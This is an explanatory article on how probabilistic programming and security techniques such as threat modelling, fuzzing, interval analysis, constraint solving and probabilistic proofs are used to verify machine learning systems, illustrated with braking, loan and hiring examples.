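# Probabilistic programming and cybersecurity methods for verifying machine learning systems

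## What verifying a learned system means

A learned system is software in which at least one component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data. Carmakers use such components to find pedestrians in camera images, and banks can use them to score loan applications. Verifying a learned system means producing evidence that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, a statistical bound or a search that found no failure, and these support very different conclusions.

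Engineers and researchers have borrowed many of their methods for verifying learned systems from two older fields. Probabilistic programming offers languages for describing an uncertain environment as a program, which a computer can use to calculate or estimate the chance of failure. Cybersecurity offers ways to analyse software, attack it, restrict which data may influence its actions and detect tampering.

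### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

Conventional software can be verified to a high standard. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), such a proof needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier then returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. All three inputs are hard to supply for trained networks.

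A neural network is a list of numbers, called weights, and some fixed arithmetic. An inspector can compare conventional code with the design it implements, but nobody wrote a design for the weights. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks of identical shape, each with two inputs and three intermediate units. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a reader can work out by hand that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs look like a rough version of the same function, but a reader cannot tell from the weights whether it is one, or how far it strays on other inputs, even though the network is tiny compared with modern ones, which have millions or billions of weights.

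A property such as "recognises pedestrians" has no formal definition. Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head would require someone to define a leg in terms of pixels, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out a person in a wheelchair. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests "person" as closer to what engineers intend, and concludes that the dataset has to count as part of the specification. This is workable, but any gap in the dataset becomes a gap in the specification, and a check against the same dataset will not reveal it. *Generate and Verify* (2020) goes further and calls a formal, non-statistical specification of correct pedestrian classification impossible. Bollig remarks, using the example of dogs and cats, that anyone who could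 write down such a definition would probably not need the network.

Researchers have found ways round this, none of them free. They can prove something weaker than correctness, most often local robustness. In the definition that Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give, a model f is locally robust at an input x if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′), for every x′.

This property means that no change to the input of size ε or smaller alters the network's answer. Checking it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, and a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post still passes if it makes the same mistake for every input within ε.

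*CAMUS* (2019) also proposes making a simulator part of the verification problem. The simulator's settings specify what each image contains, such as a pedestrian in a street, so they supply the missing definition. The proof then covers only simulated images, and it still requires a formal description of the image-generating code, which CAMUS left for later work.

Seshia and colleagues recommend leaving the network without an exact specification and specifying the whole car instead. The testing toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) takes this route, and so do Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a driving benchmark. Their first rule reads, in symbols,

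G[T₁,T₂] (∀ j ∈ V : p₀(t) ∩ pⱼ(t) = ∅).

At every moment t from T₁ to T₂, and for every pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user j, the area p₀ that the car occupies must not overlap the area pⱼ that the road user occupies. This rule applies to the whole vehicle and does not refer to a camera or a network. Whole-vehicle rules still involve choices. For the rule on keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues can score a drive by its single worst approach or by the sum of all its approaches, and the choice can change which of two drives scores better. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still lists the "specification bottleneck" first among its challenges.

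### An uncertain street as a program

Specifying the whole car makes the third input, the environment, matter more. Engineers can prove that a device driver works correctly in any environment that satisfies a few constraints. But Seshia and colleagues warn that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model that permits too much produces many spurious bug reports. For example, a model that lets pedestrians appear anywhere will include cases where one appears one centimetre from the bumper. It therefore helps if the model also specifies how likely different situations are.

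A probabilistic program does this. It is a program that makes random choices, and may condition on observations, and so defines a probability distribution. Here is one for automatic braking, with invented numbers:

```
light     = choose(day: 0.8, night: 0.2)
speed     = choose(10: 0.5, 15: 0.5)      # car, metres per second
gap       = uniform(10, 60)               # metres to the pedestrian
delay     = 0.5 if light is day else 1.5  # seconds before braking starts
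needed    = speed * delay + speed^2 / 10  # metres the car needs to stop
collision = needed > gap
```

Each run produces one scene. The `delay` line stands in for the learned detector, which is slower in the dark. The last lines are a very small world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to a system's outputs.

Inference means calculating or approximating the probabilities that such a program defines. In this example, they can be calculated with simple arithmetic. By day the car needs 15 metres to stop at the lower speed and 30 at the higher, and the gap is shorter than those distances with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. By night it needs 25 and 45 metres, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Weighting the four cases by how often they occur gives a collision in 30% of scenes. Inference can also work from an outcome back to its likely causes. If an engineer adds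 the observation that a collision happened, the probability that it was night rises from one fifth to one third, so she knows where to look for the fault.

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the ability to condition distinguishes these languages from ordinary ones with a random-number generator. Conditioning is also the computationally demanding part, because exact answers usually require a sum or an integral over every possible combination of hidden values. Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* includes the problem of finding the chance that a candidate wins, given a poll of 51 votes to 49 and no other knowledge. To approximate the answer by brute force, a computer runs the program millions of times, discards every run whose simulated poll does not match the real one, and calculates the fraction of the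 remaining runs in which the candidate wins, which is 0.58.

The usual example of such a language for real vehicles is Scenic, introduced in *Scenic* (2018) for training and testing perception systems. Chang and colleagues print a program that picks a random four-way junction from a map and draws another car's speed and the tested car's braking strength from ranges. A driving simulator then runs the scene. The real detector can replace a line like `delay`, but then no one can calculate the probabilities by hand.

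### Four claims that people confuse

The braking car can illustrate four statements that all pass for "we verified it".

Checking all four combinations of light and speed in the program proves the property that *if the pedestrian is at least 45 metres away, the car stops in time*. For a neural network, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, a verifier typically takes the network and the negation of the property and looks for an input that satisfies both. If none exists, the property holds. If one exists, it is a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Incomplete verifiers work on a simplified, deliberately pessimistic version of the network, which makes them faster on large networks, but they raise false alarms or return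 "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. In practice, verification is limited by network size. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the networks in the field's annual competition have at most a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

*The car collides in at most 35% of scenes.* This is a claim about probability, and it depends on how often each scene occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure probability of a network N as

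G = Σₓ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × Op(x),

where f gives the right answer, the term 1{…} equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability of meeting input x. Change the profile and the number changes. If night driving rises from 20% to 60% of scenes, the same car with the same detector collides in 40% of them, and the claim is false. When the number comes from samples, a second probability enters. A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence, such as 99%, and for a stated distribution of inputs; a tighter bound takes more samples.

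A tester who ran 1,000 scenes and saw no collision may have run all of them by day, at 10 metres per second, with the pedestrian 20 metres away. If a search finds a failure, anyone can replay it to confirm that it exists. If a search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, explains that finding n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, while the engineer wants to know that at most n exist. The engineer also cannot convert a search that found no failures into a probability of failure if a tool chose the inputs because they seemed likely to cause failures, since those inputs are not a sample from the operational profile.

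*The detector in this car is the one that the engineers approved.* All the numbers above concern a detector with delays of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. If a supplier has since retrained it, or someone has replaced the file, those numbers are not evidence about the car on the road. A milder version of this problem arises even when nobody changes the file. Alberti and colleagues point out that programs often rescale a network's inputs before running it, in a step that is not in the network file, and that most verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while computers use rounded ones. The proof may therefore apply to a slightly different program from the one that runs.

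### Inputs from chance and inputs from an attacker

The 30% figure assumes that the scene is random. Someone who wants the same car to collide can raise the figure to 50% just by keeping the street dark. If he can also choose when to push a dummy into the road, he can cause a collision every time by waiting until the car is 12 metres away, because even at the slower speed in daylight it needs 15 metres to stop.

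When inputs arise by chance, the failure probability is a sum over failing inputs weighted by how likely each one is, so a rare failure adds little to it. An attacker, however, needs only one failing input that they can produce. A detector that fails on one image in a billion works very well on images that arise by chance, but it offers no protection against someone who has found a failing image and can show it to the camera. Defending against an attacker requires a claim about every input they can produce, so the first step is to specify those inputs. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Local robustness uses a simple threat model in which the attacker can alter the image by at most ε.

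Requiring a network to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of an image is rather artificial. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that nobody can list all the natural images around which the answer should stay constant, and that researchers pick small, regular neighbourhoods mainly because people agree that everything inside them belongs to the same class. They also warn against testing with only one kind of attack. A network can withstand a quick method of crafting misleading images and still be fooled by a slower one that needs more computation.

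### Methods borrowed from security

Threat modelling comes first because the other methods depend on it. A team lists what is worth attacking, who might attack it and how, and then decides which attacks its evidence has to cover. For the braking car, the attacks might include stickers on a pedestrian's coat, a laser aimed at the camera and a tampered software update.

Program analysis derives facts about a program from its code, without running it on every input. An analyser might track the range of values each variable can take and show that an array index always stays in bounds. Researchers apply the same idea to neural networks by tracking a set of images through the layers all at once. If the analyser is sound, what it proves holds for every image in the set.

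Fuzzing means running a program on many generated or mutated inputs to find failures. It takes little effort and little insight into the code. Goodfellow and Papernot cite its success in computer security as a reason to hope that methods close to testing can provide partial verification. When fuzzing finds no failures, that doesn't prove there are none.

In red teaming, people or tools attack a system with its owner's consent. Skilled attackers combine weaknesses that no automatic search was built to look for, such as a misleading prompt and a carelessly set file permission. What they find depends on their skill, their time and the access the owner grants.

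Information-flow control uses ordinary code outside the model to restrict which data may influence which actions. For example, it might let an email assistant read a stranger's message but prevent the message's text from influencing who receives a payment. Because the model doesn't enforce this restriction, it can hold even when the message has completely misled the model.

Cryptographic integrity checks show whether a model file is the same one that was approved. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from the file, and in practice nobody can alter a single weight without changing the fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to whoever approved the file, but neither method tests whether the model is good.

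### Which evidence answers which question

Work on these methods yields seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Proof | Does a property hold for every input in a stated set, or does the failure probability in a stated model stay below a bound? |
| Sampling | How often does the system fail under a stated distribution of inputs, and with what confidence? |
| Experiment | How many failures does a method find on chosen test systems, and at what cost? |
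| Field trial | Does a result from simulation hold on a real road or runway? |
| Observation | What has gone wrong in systems already in use, or under expert attack? |
| Argument | Would a method work if somebody could meet its assumptions? |
| Interview | What keeps practitioners from using a method? |

A single study may mix them. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study an automatic-braking system much like the one above, using a real object detector in a driving simulator. They record how often the detector reports an obstacle at known distances and turn the counts into intervals, wide enough to allow for limited data and for variation within each band of distances. They combine these intervals with a model of the car's controller and motion. A model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a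 model, then computes the lowest probability of avoiding a collision that the intervals allow. The calculation is a proof, but the intervals come from samples, so the bound holds with high probability, not certainty. It also applies only to the conditions in which the detector data were collected, which might not include a foggy road.

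## Proofs about probabilistic programs

In the braking example, one line of the program stood in for the learned detector. An engineer can replace that line with a real trained model. The program then generates inputs and feeds them to the model, and a computer can sometimes calculate or bound the probability of a bad event such as a collision. The result is a theorem that the model fails with probability at most p.

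### A loan model and its applicants

Morettin's *Probabilistic formal verification of AI/ML systems* motivates this kind of work with the example of a bank's lending model. Suppose that incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand a year in group A and between 0 and 80 thousand in group B, and that the model approves anyone who earns more than 40 thousand.

```
group    = choose(A: 0.5, B: 0.5)
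income   = uniform(0, 100) if group is A else uniform(0, 80)
approved = income > 40
```

The first two lines are the population program and the third is the model. A common fairness rule, which derives from a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, requires

P(approved | B) / P(approved | A) ≥ 0.8.

The model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. The ratio is 0.83, which has no sampling error, so the model passes.

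If the top of group B's range is 70 instead of 80, the model approves 30 out of every 70 people in group B, or 43%, and the ratio falls to 0.71, so the same model fails. It fails whenever the top of the range is below about 76.9. Someone who writes 80 when the true value is 76 therefore has a valid proof that an unfair model is fair.

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani have the developer describe the system and a verifier, such as a regulator, supply the property and the model of the environment. This keeps the bank from choosing the population it is judged on, but the proof still assumes that the regulator's population model is accurate, without testing it.

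### Filling a region with boxes

FairSquare was an early tool for proofs of this kind. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hiring program. The population program draws an ethnicity score, the rank of the applicant's college and the applicant's years of experience, and it adds five places to the college rank of anyone in the protected group. The model is a small decision tree, which hires people who attended a top-five college or whose experience is high relative to their college's rank. The tree doesn't use ethnicity, but college rank depends on it, and FairSquare proves that the ratio of the protected group's hiring rate to everyone else's is below 0.9. When experience counts five times as much, FairSquare proves that the ratio is above 0.9.

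The tool first removes the conditional probabilities, which are awkward to compute directly. It rewrites the ratio as

P(hired and protected) × P(not protected) / [P(hired and not protected) × P(protected)].

It then translates both programs into one logical formula, in which the outputs of the population program equal the inputs of the model. If each random draw is an axis, the applicants who are both protected and hired fill a region of space. The probability that an applicant falls in that region is the region's volume, weighted by how common each point is.

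Volumes of irregular regions are hard to compute, but boxes are easy. If the draws are independent, the probability of a box is

P(box) = ∏ᵢ [Fᵢ(uᵢ) − Fᵢ(lᵢ)],

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the box along axis i, and Fᵢ(x) is the probability that draw i comes out at x or less. FairSquare therefore asks an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist, for a box that lies wholly inside the region. It adds up the box's probability, forbids any overlap with that box and asks for another. The running total is a lower bound on the probability. Doing the same for the region's complement gives an upper bound.

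Suppose a model approves applicants whose income is at least as large as their debts, and both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The approval region is a triangle with probability 0.5. The box with income from 50 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50 fits inside the triangle and has probability 0.25. Its mirror image fits inside the refusal region, so the approval probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Adding two boxes half as wide to each region narrows this to between 0.375 and 0.625. No finite number of boxes fills a triangle, but a total of 127 in each region brings the gap between the bounds below 0.01. The tool can stop as soon as both bounds on the ratio are on the same side of the threshold.

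The solver could spend time on boxes that have zero width or contain almost no applicants. To avoid this, FairSquare approximates each distribution with a few steps, like a coarse histogram, and has the solver look for large boxes first. A poor approximation slows the tool down but does not make its answer wrong. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds always contain the true value and converge to it.

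The FairSquare evaluation paired 13 small decision programs, most of them trained on census data to predict whether someone has a high income, with three population programs each, which made 39 problems. Each problem required women's rate of high-salary decisions to exceed 85% of men's. FairSquare settled 32 of them, 21 as fair and 11 as unfair, with a limit of 15 minutes for each stage of the calculation. The largest neural network it could handle had two inputs and two hidden units. With three inputs and two hidden units, it ran out of time under all three population programs, and in one case it had narrowed the ratio only to between 0.03 and 674.7.

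These results show the same weakness as the loan example. One of the population programs treats all the variables as independent, so a person's sex is unrelated to anything else, and FairSquare judged every model it could settle under that program to be fair. The other two are Bayesian networks, in which some variables depend on others. A decision tree with four conditions passed under the independent population and failed under both networks, although all three populations came from the same data and the tree doesn't use sex as an input. Another tree, with 16 conditions, also failed under both networks. The researchers then modified it to overturn each low-salary decision for a woman with a 15% probability. The modified tree passed under all three populations, and its accuracy on the training data fell from 79% to 76%.

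According to *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), the boxes can also serve as a certificate after the run. An outside party can check that each box lies in the right region and recompute the volumes without trusting the solver that found them. VeriFair, a later tool, estimates the same ratios from random samples, so it has a small probability of being wrong, whereas FairSquare in theory never answers incorrectly, as *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) acknowledges.

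### Cutting the boxes faster

FairSquare's solver takes up much of its running time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't use a solver. It starts with a single box containing every possible input and bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability, then repeats four steps.

1. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
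2. For each one, compute a range that is certain to contain the model's output for every input in the box.
3. If the whole range satisfies the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If the whole range violates it, subtract that probability from the upper bound.
4. Otherwise cut the box in two and put both halves back.

In the example of income and debts, the difference in the first box ranges from −100 to 100, so we can't yet tell whether everyone in it gets a loan. After two cuts, the box with income from 50 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50 has a difference between 0 and 100, so everyone in it gets a loan. For a neural network, the second step carries the range of the inputs through the layers one at a time. This takes little computation, and the computer can do it for many boxes at once.

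Boetius and colleagues prove that the method is sound. It is also complete if inputs exactly on the model's decision boundary have probability zero and the quantity under test does not exactly equal its threshold. If the threshold for a loan model were 0.8 and the true ratio were also exactly 0.8, the bounds could approach 0.8 from both sides forever without showing whether the ratio meets the threshold. An engineer can avoid this by setting a slightly stricter threshold. Floating-point error is harder to deal with. The sums of probabilities have to allow for it, and the method does not yet do so.

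On FairSquare's own benchmark, the new method took a median of 4 seconds on the problems that both tools solved, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare, and it solved four problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. It also handles much larger networks. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks for collision avoidance in uncrewed aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. For one of these networks, with two inputs varying around a reference point, the method bounded the probability of each possible output in an average of 21 seconds. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on faster hardware, according to its developers, but the reference points differed because the original training data are not public.

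The number of inputs matters more than these figures show. Boetius and colleagues tested whether a network with ten hidden units satisfied demographic parity between the sexes on income-prediction problems with one to eight inputs, such as age, education and weekly hours. With up to seven inputs, the method finished within 30 minutes on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion possible applicants, it did not finish within an hour. Widening the network to 10,000 units in the four-input problem barely changed the running time. This may not mean that the method can handle large networks in general, because the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned equally simple decision boundaries.

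### One formula for many properties

FairSquare and its successor work with boxes, which suits ratios of approval rates. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, aim for a single calculation that covers many kinds of model and property. Weighted model integration is defined by

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w_μ(x) dx.

Δ is a logical formula that may mix yes/no variables with linear inequalities. Each μ is one consistent way of settling every condition as true or false so that Δ holds, and geometrically it is a region with flat sides. The weight w_μ(x) is the density of the population at the point x in that region. The calculation integrates the density over each region and adds up the results. A conditional probability is then a ratio of two such sums:

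P(Γ | Δ) = WMI(Γ ∧ Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w).

The loan program has two conditions, membership of group A and income above 40, which give four regions. Group A has weight 0.005 per thousand of income, so its approved region, from 40 to 100, contributes 60 × 0.005 = 0.30, and its refused region contributes 0.20. Group B has weight 0.00625, and its two regions contribute 0.25 each. The approval rate in group B is therefore 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, as before.

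A requirement in this framework has a precondition, a postcondition and a threshold k, and the system passes if

P(postcondition | precondition) ≥ k.

Local robustness fits this form. It requires that, given that an input lies within ε of a reference point, the model's answer stays the same with probability at least k. For most purposes this is weaker than the version that allows no exceptions, but it distinguishes an input with one counterexample nearby from an input with thousands. The framework also covers demographic parity, and it can compare two models by computing how often they agree.

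Some properties concern two inputs. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants receive the same decision, and monotonicity requires that raising a given feature never lowers the output. To check these properties, the method makes a second copy of the program with fresh variables, draws two applicants independently, and conditions on their being similar (for fairness) or ordered (for monotonicity). This doubles the number of variables to integrate over.

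The models may be decision trees, random forests, support vector machines with piecewise-linear features, or neural networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid need an approximation. The population program can be a trained model, such as a density estimation tree, which divides the population into boxes and estimates how common each one is. Using a trained model avoids having to invent a distribution, but any bias or gap in its training data passes into the specification.

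Morettin and colleagues show why it is worth checking several properties of one model, with an example in which checking only accuracy and monotonicity would favour a discriminatory network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of eight units to predict high incomes from working hours, experience and hourly wage, once on fair synthetic data and once on data in which women earned less per hour. Both networks reached 90% accuracy. The network trained on fair data broke the monotonicity rule for one of its inputs in about 20% of the input space. The network trained on biased data learned the monotonicity rules correctly and was more robust to exaggerated claims of experience. However, its demographic parity fell sharply as its accuracy rose during training, even though sex was not an input.

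This generality makes the method slow. The largest network in their tests had three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. For each of 100 test points, the researchers checked whether a nearby input had more than a 10% chance of getting a different answer. At the largest radius tested, the points above that threshold took an average of 84 minutes each. The average fell to 46 minutes when they divided the problem into parts and solved the most promising parts first. Comparing a network of this size with a small random forest at half that radius took about 50 minutes for the points where the two models disagreed too often.

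### Systems that keep running

Unlike a loan decision, which happens once, a robot's controller acts repeatedly, so a proof that it fails with probability at most 1% per step guarantees little over a million steps. A verifier also cannot enumerate the runs of a program that may never stop. A supermartingale certificate avoids this problem by assigning a number to each state instead of following each run.

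The certificate is a function η, which one can think of as a danger score. It must satisfy three conditions:

- η(s) ≥ 0 in every state s;
- η(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state;
- E[η(next state) | s] ≤ η(s) in every state s that is not bad.

The last inequality gives the method its name: a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

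P(the system ever reaches a bad state) ≤ η(start).

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with three pence in a game that is never in his favour. His expected wealth cannot grow, so his chance of ever reaching a pound is at most 3%.

Imagine a delivery robot that starts five paces from a flight of stairs. At every step its controller moves it one pace away with probability at least 2/3, and otherwise one pace closer. Let η = (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the distance in paces. At the stairs d is 0 and η is 1, as the second condition requires. If the probability of moving away is exactly 2/3, the expected next score is

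(2/3)(1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᵈ,

which equals the present score, and a better controller only lowers it. The robot therefore falls down the stairs with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1%, however long it runs. With a neural network as the controller, the hard part is the assumption in the example. Someone has to prove that the network moves the robot away with probability at least 2/3 in every state, including states that never came up in training.

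*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to patterns over endless runs, such as a condition holding infinitely often. The method adds a counter to the state to record, for example, how often the run has entered an unwanted set of states. A certificate then proves that the run enters the set at most k times with probability at least 1 − η(start). A second type of certificate, with the inequality reversed, gives upper bounds. To find a certificate, the tool writes η as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, turns the conditions into constraints on those coefficients, and passes the constraints to a numerical optimiser.

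The tests cover 16 properties of five short looping programs, and the researchers do not describe any of them as containing a learned component. Running times ranged from 17 minutes to 8 hours on a 32-core workstation. The bounds were often loose. For one property whose simulated probability was 0.50, the tool proved a range from 0.50 to 0.75. Conditioning on an observation can widen the range further. In one such case, simulation gave 0.40 and the tool proved a range from 0.26 to 0.71.

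To cover a whole specification, Wang and colleagues multiply the bound for one part by the bound for another, but their theorem does not require the parts to be independent. This step is not valid in general. Two events that each have probability 0.5 can occur together with any probability from 0 to 0.5, while the product is 0.25. In one run, the tool also returned a lower bound of 0.508 for a probability estimated at 0.50 by simulation. The researchers attribute such cases to rounding in the optimiser.

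### Proofs checked step by step

Rounding can make a bound overshoot, and inference software has bugs like any other, so a proof produced by a large program is only as reliable as the program. Proof assistants reduce the amount of code people must trust. A person writes the proof, often with automated help, and a small program checks every step.

Sato, Aguirre and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, designed a set of logics for such proofs, called PPV. It covers programs that draw from continuous distributions, condition on observations and pass functions to one another, which are the features that make probabilistic languages useful and hard to reason about. One of their examples concerns a program that estimates an average from n random samples. If each sample has variance σ², the logic proves that

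P(error ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (nε²).

For a yes/no outcome such as loan approval, σ² is at most 0.25. With ten thousand simulated applicants, the estimated approval rate is therefore within two percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 93%. The theorem holds for any loan-approval model because it is about the estimation procedure. Hirata, Minamide and Sato later built the core of PPV in an established proof assistant, as described in *Program Logic for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs in Isabelle/HOL* (2022).

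*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) separates the randomness from the rest of the program by reparameterization, which means rewriting a random program as an ordinary function of a simple random source. In the loan example, an income in group B is 80 × u, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model approves the applicant exactly when u exceeds 0.5. The proof then splits into a fact about an ordinary function and a fact about u. The researchers automatically generate the rewritten program in the proof assistant Lean, along with some of the tedious proofs that the probabilities are well defined.

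They used this to verify the classic result that decision stumps, models that consist of a single threshold like the loan model above, are PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). This means that with enough training examples, the learned threshold is nearly right with high probability. Suppose that everyone above some unknown income repays and nobody below it does. A learner sets its threshold at the lowest income among the people in its data who repaid, so it can be wrong only about people between the true threshold and its own. For these people to make up more than a fraction ε of applicants, all n training examples must have missed the slice just above the true threshold that contains a fraction ε of applicants, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To get the error below 1% with 95% confidence, 299 examples are enough. This argument takes a few lines on paper, but a fully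 formal proof must also handle populations in which many people share exactly the same income, because a slice containing exactly a fraction ε of applicants may not exist.

Unlike the loan proof, this theorem doesn't require anyone to write a population program, because the number 299 holds for every distribution of incomes. It still requires that future applicants come from the same population as the training data, and its model, a single threshold, is about the simplest there is.

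The second result in the same work is a proof that the researchers' null model, used in a statistical test for discrimination, satisfies demographic parity. The null model describes how decisions would come out if group membership made no difference, and the test compares real decisions with it. The proof rules out an unfair baseline, which would silently invalidate every test that relied on it, but it does not show whether any real decision-maker is fair.

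### Why the models stay small

| Work | Largest learned model | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albarghouthi and colleagues | 2 hidden units | 2 | half a minute to 4 minutes |
| Boetius and colleagues, aircraft | 6 layers of 50 units | 5 | 1 hour for bounds less than 0.7 percentage points apart |
| Boetius and colleagues, income | 10 hidden units | 7 | under 30 minutes |
| Morettin and colleagues | 3 layers of 32 units | 3 | 46 minutes on average for the hardest points |
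| Wang and colleagues | none | none | 17 minutes to 8 hours |

Better engineering has improved these numbers a lot since 2017, but the underlying problem is mathematically hard. Finding one input that breaks a property is already hard, and computing a probability requires the total weight of all such inputs, which amounts to counting them. Boetius and colleagues point out that even the simplest case, a single probability with every input equally likely, is as hard as any problem in the class #P, which includes counting the solutions of a logical formula. No known method keeps the running time manageable as these problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

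Morettin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their method to the number of regions and the integral over each one. Each rectified linear unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units can form a separate region. A network with 96 units has up to 2⁹⁶ patterns, about 8 × 10²⁸, although only a small fraction can occur with three inputs. Computing the exact volume of even one flat-sided region is hard, and it gets harder as the number of inputs grows. The braking car's camera, with hundreds of thousands of pixels, is far beyond any method in the table.

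Some integrals also have no closed form, so for many programs a verifier can prove only bounds. Albarghouthi and colleagues compared FairSquare with PSI, which solves integrals symbolically and gives an exact answer when it succeeds. PSI handled most of the decision trees, whose conditions each compare one variable with a constant. When a condition combined several variables, as in support vector machines and neural networks, PSI often returned an integral that it could not evaluate.

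Bounds are often enough, and the time needed to compute them depends on how strict the requirement is. For one of the aircraft networks, an exact tool took 8 hours and 46 minutes to establish that the network violates a safety property on 1.43% of inputs. The method of Boetius and colleagues proved within ten seconds that the rate is below 3%, and within an hour that it is below 1.8%. A regulator who required a rate below 3% would therefore have an answer within seconds, but an hour would not be enough to confirm a rate below 1.5%.

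## Program-analysis proofs for neural networks

Showing that no input breaks a property is easier for a verifier than weighing every input that does. Security analysts have long needed such proofs, because one input that makes a program write past the end of an array can be enough for an attacker to take the program over. Since 2017, researchers have adapted the techniques behind these proofs to neural networks. The resulting tools can handle some networks with millions of weights, though usually only for modest properties.

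### Ranges instead of numbers

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. The network subtracts one unit's output from the other's:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0. Suppose that an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.5.

Interval analysis runs the network on ranges instead of numbers. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the analysis bounds their difference, y, between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The method is sound, meaning that the range it returns always contains every value the network can produce. But the range is loose because the analysis doesn't account for both units receiving the same x, so it includes the case in which one returns 1 and the other returns 0. It therefore can't prove that y ≤ 0.5, and the verifier returns "unknown".

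Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 0.5, both units return values between 0 and 0.5. When x is between 0.5 and 1, both return values between 0.5 and 1. In either case, y lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Every possible x falls in one of the two halves, so this proves the property.

Proving a stricter property takes more pieces: ten for y ≤ 0.1 and a thousand for y ≤ 0.001. The property y ≤ 0 is also true, but no finite number of pieces proves it. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in two makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits.

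### Solving for a counterexample

Constraint solvers avoid this looseness by keeping track of the relations between the numbers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such solver, which extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the units themselves. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver therefore lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repairs these inconsistencies as it goes.

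Now suppose x can lie between −1 and 1, so that the units can be on or off, and the solver must look for an input that makes y greater than 0.5. It might start with x = 0.6, an output of 0.6 from the first unit and an output of 0 from the second. This makes y equal to 0.6, as required, but the second unit should also have returned 0.6. Correcting that output reduces y to 0, which is too small, and raising y again makes one of the units' outputs wrong. When repairs keep undoing each other, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If x is negative, both units return 0, and otherwise both return x. In either case y is 0, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

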